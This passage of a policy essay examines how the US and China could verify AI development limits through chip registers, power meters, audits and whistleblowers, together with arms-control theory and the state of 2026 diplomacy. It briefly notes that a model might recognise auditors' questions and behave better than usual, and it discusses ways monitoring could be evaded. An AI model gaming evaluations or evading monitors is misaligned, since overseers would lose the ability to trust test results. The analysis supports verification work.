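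In the arrangement that Baker and colleagues describe, the inspecting country supplies and guards the machines so that it can trust the results, while the developer's country controls everything that leaves the building so that its secrets stay inside. Even a single pass-or-fail result may be enough for a treaty, and it would give a rival almost no useful information.

### Asking the people involved

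A large training run needs many people. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 lists 287 contributors, Meta's on Llama 3 lists 529 and Google's on Gemini lists 1,254. Suppose that 200 people know about a violation and that each has an independent 1 percent chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one reports it is 87 percent, but it falls to 18 percent if only 20 people know. A state that wanted to cheat would therefore keep the group small and choose loyal people.

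A whistleblower also needs a safe way to talk, since a government can watch its citizens' phones and computers. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring all relevant staff to make regular visits, of the same length, to a building that the inspectors control, so that an observer could not tell from the visits who had reported something. Inspectors would show each employee the parts of the declaration that the employee should recognise and ask whether those parts were true. This could expose a false record even if the employee didn't know about the violation it was hiding.

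Inspectors could interview employees, who might reveal a violation without meaning to because it is hard for a group of people to tell the same detailed lie. To protect trade secrets, both governments would agree beforehand on which questions are allowed. Better lie detectors would make interviews more reliable, but Baker and colleagues don't recommend developing them because governments could easily abuse them.

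Intelligence agencies can look for hidden sites without the host country's permission by recruiting sources, intercepting messages or tracking purchases from specialised suppliers. Their evidence is harder to use in public, because other countries may not trust it and the agencies may not want to reveal their sources. Good counterintelligence can also defeat these methods.

All of these human methods could become weaker if AI systems take over more AI research, since fewer people would then know what a developer was doing.

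### How soon the methods could be ready

| Method | What it mainly detects | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Chip register and counts on site | Missing or substituted chips | Less than a year (Scher and Thiergart) |
| Joint monitoring of data-centre exits | Removal of chips | Less than two years (Scher and Thiergart) |
| Location signals from chips | Chips moved to another region | Two to four years (Scher and Thiergart) |
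| Power meters and network taps | Undeclared work at known sites | Perhaps several months for some devices (Harack and colleagues), but the analysis has unsolved problems (Baker and colleagues) |
| Sealed box with a security processor | Undeclared or forbidden work | Two to five years (Scher and Thiergart) |
| New security features in chips | Undeclared or forbidden work | Several years before they cover a meaningful share of chips (Harack and colleagues) |
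| Repeating work in a neutral data centre | False records of training or tests | Needs years of development first (Scher and Thiergart) |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Any violation that staff know about | Could start soon, but with unclear reliability (Baker and colleagues) |

Some of the missing engineering work began in 2026. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, by the hardware company Amodo, describes two pilots. Amodo is building a system that combines network taps with repeated computation on a rack of Nvidia H200s. It also supplied the equipment for the November study of electric current. The startup Lucid Computing is running a test site with H100 servers in a research cluster, where a government-funded team tries to defeat the monitoring. That team controls the test plan and publishes its results, including failures.

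Both companies have an interest in showing that verification is possible, and their announcement gives no detection rates. Lucid's arrangement is still the more useful kind of test, because a monitoring device that works on a cooperative operator may fail against one determined to evade it. A treaty would also need to cover far more hardware than a rack. Baker and colleagues estimate that precise monitoring might require a sensor or tap for every AI chip in a data centre, which means millions of devices.

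### Whether the safety audit was sound

Even if inspectors could check a developer's computing perfectly, they would learn which models it had trained, but not whether anyone had audited them properly. A safety test uses so little computing that inspectors couldn't tell if the developer had skipped it. A test that occupied 100 chips for a day would take about 3.5 × 10^21 operations, or 0.0035 percent of a training run of 10^26 operations. Tests in which novices attempt laboratory work with a model's help would be even harder to detect, because most of the work happens away from the computers.

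Inspectors would have to examine the audit itself, in roughly these steps:

1. The auditor records a hash of the model it tested.
2. Inspectors confirm that the model in the data centre has the same hash.
3. They repeat a sample of the auditor's tests in the neutral centre and compare the results.
4. They interview the auditor and the developer's staff separately about who chose the tests and whether the developer refused any access.
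5. They read the audit contract and payment records for signs that the auditor wasn't independent.

Developers adjust their models often, and even the smallest change produces a new hash, so the treaty would have to say which changes require a new audit. A hash of the model also doesn't cover the filters around it, which a developer can switch off separately.

If all five steps went well, inspectors could reasonably believe that an independent auditor had tested the right model and reported the results honestly. They still wouldn't know whether the tests were any good. A threshold as lax as the 90 percent in the Illinois example would let a dangerous model pass even if the test were repeated. A model that recognises the auditor's questions and behaves better than usual may also do so in the neutral centre.

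The neutral centre offers a partial remedy. The inspecting country could bring its own secret tests and run them there on the developer's model without seeing the weights or revealing the questions. A failure would be good evidence that the original audit had missed something. A pass would mean less, since Scher and Thiergart consider the science of evaluation too immature to establish many important properties of a model. The two countries would also have to agree beforehand on what counts as failure, which is a judgement about acceptable risk rather than a measurement.

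### Efficiency, dispersed training and military sites

Better training methods would weaken any scheme based on counting chips. If the computing needed keeps falling by two-thirds each year, the rate cited in the treaty draft by Scher and colleagues, then after three years a developer could match the 29,000-chip run with about 1,100 chips, at a site drawing about 1 megawatt.

Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest lowering the legal threshold whenever a model reaches a given test score with less computing power than earlier models needed. This would keep the rule up to date, but each reduction would extend it to more companies and smaller sites. Baker and colleagues doubt that any scheme could hold back a fixed level of capability forever. They see verification as a way to watch the most advanced models closely while the rest of society prepares defences against what those models can do.

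Harack and colleagues assume, as a deliberately pessimistic case, that developers will be able to train a large model across many data centres with little loss of efficiency. Inspectors would then have to cover small data centres as well as large ones. Dispersed training would weaken inspections more than it would weaken a good chip register, because a register doesn't depend on how many buildings the chips are in. More sites may also mean more staff who could report a violation.

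Inspectors may also struggle to identify the large amount of computing that developers now do after the initial training. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many problems and the developer strengthens whatever worked. Much of this work is producing answers, so on a power meter it may look like ordinary service to customers. The slow connections that allow inference might also allow much of this training. The Illinois Act counts this later work towards its threshold, and a treaty would need to do the same. To enforce that, inspectors would have to know what a model was producing answers for, probably by examining samples of the work in the neutral centre.

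Military sites are the hardest to check. Harack and colleagues expect that, even after five years of effort, states could verify compliance with detailed rules on AI-enabled weapons only to a limited extent. They suggest research into military data centres built inside shipping containers. Inspectors would examine and seal a container, and the armed forces could then move it to a secret location with monitoring equipment inside.

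The alternative is to exempt some military chips from inspection and limit their number. With 5,000 exempt chips, a government could complete a run of 10^26 operations in about 19 months. With 500, it would need almost 16 years at present efficiency, but a large military would probably refuse such a low limit.

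## Why governments accept or refuse verification

Even with perfect inspection methods, governments would still have to let inspectors in. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that states refuse because inspectors checking compliance would also learn things that could help the other side win a war. They offer this as a reason why rivals seldom agree to limit weapons, even though they could save money by doing so. The usual explanation is that each side fears the other will cheat in secret, but Coe and Vaynman think this is incomplete because a state could prove its honesty by allowing inspections.

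### Too little access or too much

An agreement can work only if inspectors get enough access that a state expects to lose by cheating. But they must not learn so much that their own government would gain more by attacking, or by winning an arms race, than by keeping the agreement. If inspectors need more access than the host can safely give, no agreement will work.

Suppose a state secretly starts a weapons project. In a simplified version of Coe and Vaynman's model, which leaves out the discount for delay, the state does better by keeping its promise if

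[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λ × G − k

Here λ is the chance that the project succeeds in the next three months, and τ is the chance that inspectors notice the project if it hasn't succeeded. S is the benefit of the agreement, which the state loses if the other side finds out about the project. G is the gain from having the weapon compared with being caught, and k is the cost of the project. The other side always learns of a success, because the state wants to use its new power in bargaining.

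If S is 20, G is 100 and k is 2, inspectors need at least a 33 percent chance of noticing the project when its chance of success is 10 percent, and about an 88 percent chance when its chance of success is 20 percent. Suppose that any access giving inspectors more than a 60 percent chance would also expose the host to attack. An agreement is then possible when the project has a 10 percent chance of success, with a detection rate between 33 and 60 percent. When the chance of success is 20 percent, no level of access satisfies both sides, even though neither has become less trustworthy.

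The model also implies that rivals could always reach an agreement, however tempting it was to cheat, if inspections revealed cheating and nothing else. The host could then safely allow as much inspection as the other side wanted.

The history that Coe and Vaynman examine mostly fits this pattern. In the 1920s and 1930s the great powers limited large warships, which took years to build and were easy for spies to see. They did not limit aircraft, because factories making civilian planes could quickly switch to bombers and only inspectors could have monitored them. Britain opposed such inspections partly because they would have revealed that its military stocks had run low. A minister worried about showing "the bareness of the cupboard" to France, which relied on a British promise of protection.

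In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspecting Soviet missile sites anywhere and at any time, then realised that it couldn't accept the same inspections at home. The INF Treaty became possible after negotiators settled for limited checks at the gates of one factory in each country.

Iraq shows what can happen when no such compromise exists. After the Gulf War, it obstructed inspectors at Saddam Hussein's palaces and at the office that both hid its weapons programmes and ran his personal security. The United States was trying to overthrow him, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. American officials took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons, but Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996. The United States invaded in 2003.

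Coe and Vaynman argue that without this conflict between transparency and security, Iraq would have had no reason to refuse inspections and the war would not have happened. That is probably too strong, since they also note that Iraq planned to restart its programmes once sanctions ended, and permanent inspections would have prevented that. They calculate that the arms races they studied account for almost 40 percent of the world's military spending over two centuries. That figure indicates how much is at stake, but it doesn't measure how much of the spending an agreement could have prevented. Other scholars put more weight on domestic politics. Coe and Vaynman reply that domestic opponents are hard to satisfy because the other side can't accept the inspections that would reassure them.

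### An inspector inside an AI laboratory

The danger to the host depends on what other secrets are kept alongside what the inspectors came to check. A laboratory that serves both the public and the armed forces has many. Suppose Chinese inspectors visit an American developer to look for an undeclared training run. The computing logs that could reveal the run might also show how much work the developer does for the military. Chinese intelligence would learn from interviews which engineers to recruit, and a review of the laboratory's security would reveal weaknesses that a thief could exploit.

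Espionage during inspections is a greater risk for AI models than it was for Soviet missiles. An inspector who measured a missile could not take it home, but a spy who copied a model's weights would give the inspecting country the capability itself. American laboratories have more reason to fear this kind of theft than Chinese developers that publish their weights, though those developers may still have secret training methods and military customers. The Chinese government may worry more about what inspectors would learn about its closed political system.

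| Access | Chance of finding a hidden training run | What else the visitors could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images, power use and chip sales, from outside | Low, except for very large sites | Little that spies could not already find |
| Meters, hashes and repeated work in a neutral data centre | Potentially high at known sites, once the methods are ready | Total computing capacity and how busy it is |
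| Logs, staff and weights on the developer's premises | High at known sites | Military work, training methods and perhaps the model itself |

These rough ratings suggest that an agreement is most likely to be possible at the middle level. But that level depends on technology that isn't ready, so for now governments have to choose between a level that lets them see too little and one that makes them reveal too much.

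Coe and Vaynman suggest using a third party that sees everything and reports only whether the state has complied. The neutral data centre would do this job. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a technology policy think tank, describes a version in which the third party is itself an AI system. It would read the secret files, answer a narrow question such as whether anyone had broken the agreement, and then have its memory wiped. Both countries would have to trust that neither had tampered with it, much as Iraq would have had to trust that no inspector worked for the CIA.

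Governments could also keep inspectors away from the most sensitive sites. Coe and Vaynman point out that the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran allowed close monitoring of reactors and enrichment plants but not of the military bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives for a bomb. An AI agreement could leave out military data centres, but a government could then move forbidden training into them. Vaynman and Volpe (2023) describe the wider dilemma in *Dual Use Deception*. When a technology has both civilian and military uses, states want to limit the military use without giving up the civilian benefits.

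### Speed, disagreement and enforcement

Rapid progress in AI increases the gain from cheating. IFP estimates that Chinese and open-weight models are about eight months behind the best American ones. If the United States stopped training and China secretly continued at its usual pace, China could close that gap within eight months, possibly before inspectors were sure it was cheating.

One way to reduce the monitoring an agreement needs is to set a looser limit. Coe and Vaynman note that a limit of a hundred nuclear weapons needs less monitoring than a complete ban, because an extra weapon changes the balance of power less when both sides already have some. By the same reasoning, a rule that slowed AI development would need less inspection than one that stopped it. Controlling the chip supply would also help, as long as China still needs foreign chips. A government that can't quickly get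 more chips needs longer to benefit from cheating.

Governments also disagree about what the danger is. Trachtenberg (2025), in *Why Arms Control Must Fail*, argues that meaningful arms control is impossible because China and Russia want to change the existing order while the United States wants to preserve it. His argument is about weapons in general, but an American official could apply it to AI. However, Maurer's *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) finds that past agreements succeeded without a shared purpose. Some supporters of the 1972 treaty on missile defences hoped it would bring disarmament, others stability, and others an American advantage.

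Two governments can agree to audits without sharing a theory of AI risk. One might accept them because it fears losing control of AI, and the other because it fears terrorists. They would still have to agree on what the auditor tests. Acton, McDonald and Vaddi addressed a similar disagreement about nuclear weapons by proposing five limited, practical measures that China, Russia and the United States could adopt separately or together.

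Ratification takes time. The president must first submit a treaty to the US Senate, where two-thirds of the senators voting must approve it, or 67 if all vote. The new Democratic majority of at least 56 would therefore need up to 11 Republican votes. After the Cold War, according to CISSM's *Rethinking the Unthinkable* (2019), many supporters of binding treaties decided that joint projects and voluntary transparency could reduce nuclear dangers faster. An unratified agreement can also last for some years. The Senate never approved the SALT II treaty of 1979, but both superpowers broadly kept to its limits until 1986. However, a new president can drop such an agreement as easily as a predecessor made it.

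Some countries will stay outside any agreement, and a developer could move to one of them. Supporters of a smaller group reply that countries with control over the chip supply could start without the others. In November the United States and nine partners, including Japan, South Korea and the United Kingdom, signed a declaration on AI supply chains, promising to work together against the theft and smuggling of sensitive AI technology (VOA, 2026). The ten do not include Taiwan, which makes most of the leading chips, or the Netherlands, which makes the machines needed to produce them. The declaration protects supply chains and does not set safety rules for developers, but a treaty could use similar cooperation to track chips.

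Enforcement of arms control agreements has a poor record. *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control*, from the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, lists the INF Treaty, the Open Skies Treaty on observation flights and the treaty on conventional forces in Europe among the agreements governments have abandoned. Supporters of reciprocal inspection reply that each side can punish the other by ending its own cooperation, as under New START. In Coe and Vaynman's model, a state that detects cheating can also build up its own arms or go to war. These threats work best if inspectors find a violation early enough for the other side to respond.

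Reciprocity doesn't remove the conflict between transparency and security, though. Coe and Vaynman's main results still hold when they extend the model to two states that can both arm, in an online appendix. Reciprocal inspection may also be lopsided. The United States has about five times as much AI computing power as China, so inspecting the same share of each country's chips would expose far more American work. New START avoided a similar argument by giving each side the same number of visits.

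All these replies assume that governments want an agreement. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* argues that rivals must be open to a deal in principle before it is useful to discuss how to enforce one. Even then, each side may hold out for better terms.

### Where the US-China talks stand

President Trump and President Xi Jinping met in Beijing in May 2026, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. After the May meeting, Fudan University (2026) called the long-term prospects for cooperation on AI promising. DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, which includes views from American and other specialists, expressed less certainty about what the new channels for dialogue would achieve.

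The September meeting between the US and China produced two agreements on AI, which the White House now calls "super intelligence". One set up a regular dialogue on its risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November. The other was for a channel through which the two governments could contact each other about incidents. Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, notes that the White House fact sheet doesn't define an incident. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, says it was also unclear what each side would have to tell the other.

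If agents like those that attacked Hugging Face broke into a Chinese power company, Chinese officials might think the US government had ordered the attack. A quick call over such a channel could prevent retaliation, provided the officials believed what they were told.

On 10 November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping the technology subject to human judgement. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) quotes him as adding that the two countries' interests "will not always coincide". Such an exchange could eventually lead to common tests, which would let officials in one country understand an auditor's report from the other. But the exchange would show only how each country says it tests models, not whether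 any developer had carried out those tests.

Just before the Shenzhen meeting, VOA, citing Reuters, reported that the incident channel was not yet working and that communication still relied largely on direct contact between senior officials.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for more communication and coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control, according to the Chinese account in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* reported shortly afterwards that the United States had not published its own account. Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. VOA notes that no written statement released after the talks mentions this agreement,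 so there is no agreed wording to check.

The reported terms of the September agreement, Bessent's speech and the Shenzhen meeting do not mention independent audits or inspections. The closest term is a voluntary exchange of testing practices. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

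### What each government objects to

In Shenzhen, Trump said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" superintelligence. He called the technology "almost completely good", with some bad elements to watch, and said regulation could destroy its potential. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology adviser, supports dialogue with other countries but wrote in September that this dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". He said an international authority over AI would be "a globalist scheme of control".

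This position rules out the international organisations that Trager and Belfield propose, at least under this administration, but it may still allow an agreement between two governments to inspect each other, as the United States and Russia did under New START. Kratsios might object to such an agreement as a step towards global control. Opinion in Congress is divided. In November Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic representative, called for lawmakers to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence.

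China's government presents its objection as a matter of fairness. In its 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative, it said that every country has an equal right to develop and use AI, and it opposed exclusive groups and technological barriers that hold other countries back. When reporters asked about the ten-country declaration in November, Mao Ning, a foreign ministry spokesperson, said that AI should benefit all humanity and that China opposed dividing countries along ideological lines. China is more open than the United States to international institutions, and in 2025 it proposed a world organisation for cooperation on AI.

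From this point of view, an agreement to slow the most advanced development could make an American lead permanent. The suspicion has some basis, because American policy aims to stay ahead. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department made it harder to use some advanced chips and servers remotely, and two Chinese ministries objected, as Global Times reports. Chip controls could help enforce a treaty, but China will find it hard to see them that way while the United States uses them to compete. If the United States offered to relax some controls in return for inspections, its officials would worry that China would keep the chips and later expel the inspectors.

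### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

In July 2026, two months before Amodei's essay on the same theme, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". IFP identifies three claims behind the request: companies are close to fully automating AI research, full automation would pose serious risks, and having the option to slow down is a good response.

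IFP finds some evidence for the first claim but considers the other two hard to measure. It notes that independent tests up to August showed no recent acceleration in AI capabilities, but still favours preparing now. It argues that without better verification, an international agreement would have to rely on intrusive measures such as large-scale inspections or shutting down data centres, and "pacing" could come to mean a complete halt.

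IFP wants governments and companies to decide in advance which kinds of automated research are too risky. A developer that crossed this threshold would have incentives to move people and computing power to safety research or useful applications. This conditional approach also addresses the dispute over the danger, because someone who doubts that AI research will ever reach the threshold loses little by agreeing to it.

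Even by a generous count, only about 50 people in the world work on technical verification of AI. IFP proposes that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing body, lead a consortium with industry to speed up the work. The consortium would provide hardware for experiments and later build a data centre whose workloads could be verified. A good prototype cluster for the experiments could cost tens of millions of dollars.

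The most interesting proposal is a competition in which each team would get a small cluster of AI chips and sign a mock agreement on how to use it. Teams could win prizes by breaking the agreement without being caught, or by proving that another team had broken it. Like the trial at Lucid Computing's test site, the competition would show how well a method works against people trying to defeat it.

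Project Vela is a good precedent for preparing early. The US research agency ARPA began it in 1959 to develop ways of detecting nuclear explosions, four years before the treaty banning tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. IFP also suggests that the United States use its dialogue with China to write joint guidelines on rapid AI progress and prepare verification measures. That would go well beyond what the two governments have announced.

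### Whether early preparation is a mistake

A sceptic could object that preparation gives away an advantage. If American researchers publish how their sensors work, China learns how to evade them. Building the tools also signals that the United States might accept limits, so Chinese negotiators could hold out for better terms while their own developers catch up. This risk would look worse if, as Trachtenberg believes, rivals don't share American aims.

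The worry about evasion is weaker than it seems, because a treaty partner would have to understand and trust the equipment anyway. A sensor that stops working once a rival understands it would be useless for a treaty, though intelligence agencies might still want to keep it secret. IFP wants these agencies to develop their own ways of monitoring foreign computing power, which need no cooperation from the other side. It also recommends tighter chip controls to extend the American lead. Tighter controls protect the US position if talks fail, but they give China more reason to doubt that verification is meant to restrain both countries.

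The other objection is that the tools would make control of AI seem normal. Once a data centre can prove what it is running, a government can demand that proof for purposes unrelated to catastrophic risk. IFP itself suggests another use: companies could prove that they had not trained their models on dangerous virology data. That may be a sensible safeguard, but it shows how easily the purposes could multiply. IFP recognises the general danger, and one of its criteria for any policy is that it should not create a regulatory system likely to be misused.

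IFP answers that a government without precise tools may adopt crude ones after a disaster, such as the broad bans on new data centres that some politicians have already proposed. This is a good argument for funding research and trials, which commit nobody to a treaty. It is a weaker argument for installing monitoring equipment in every commercial data centre, because the equipment would remain if the talks failed. Congress could pay for the research now and require a separate vote before the equipment became compulsory.
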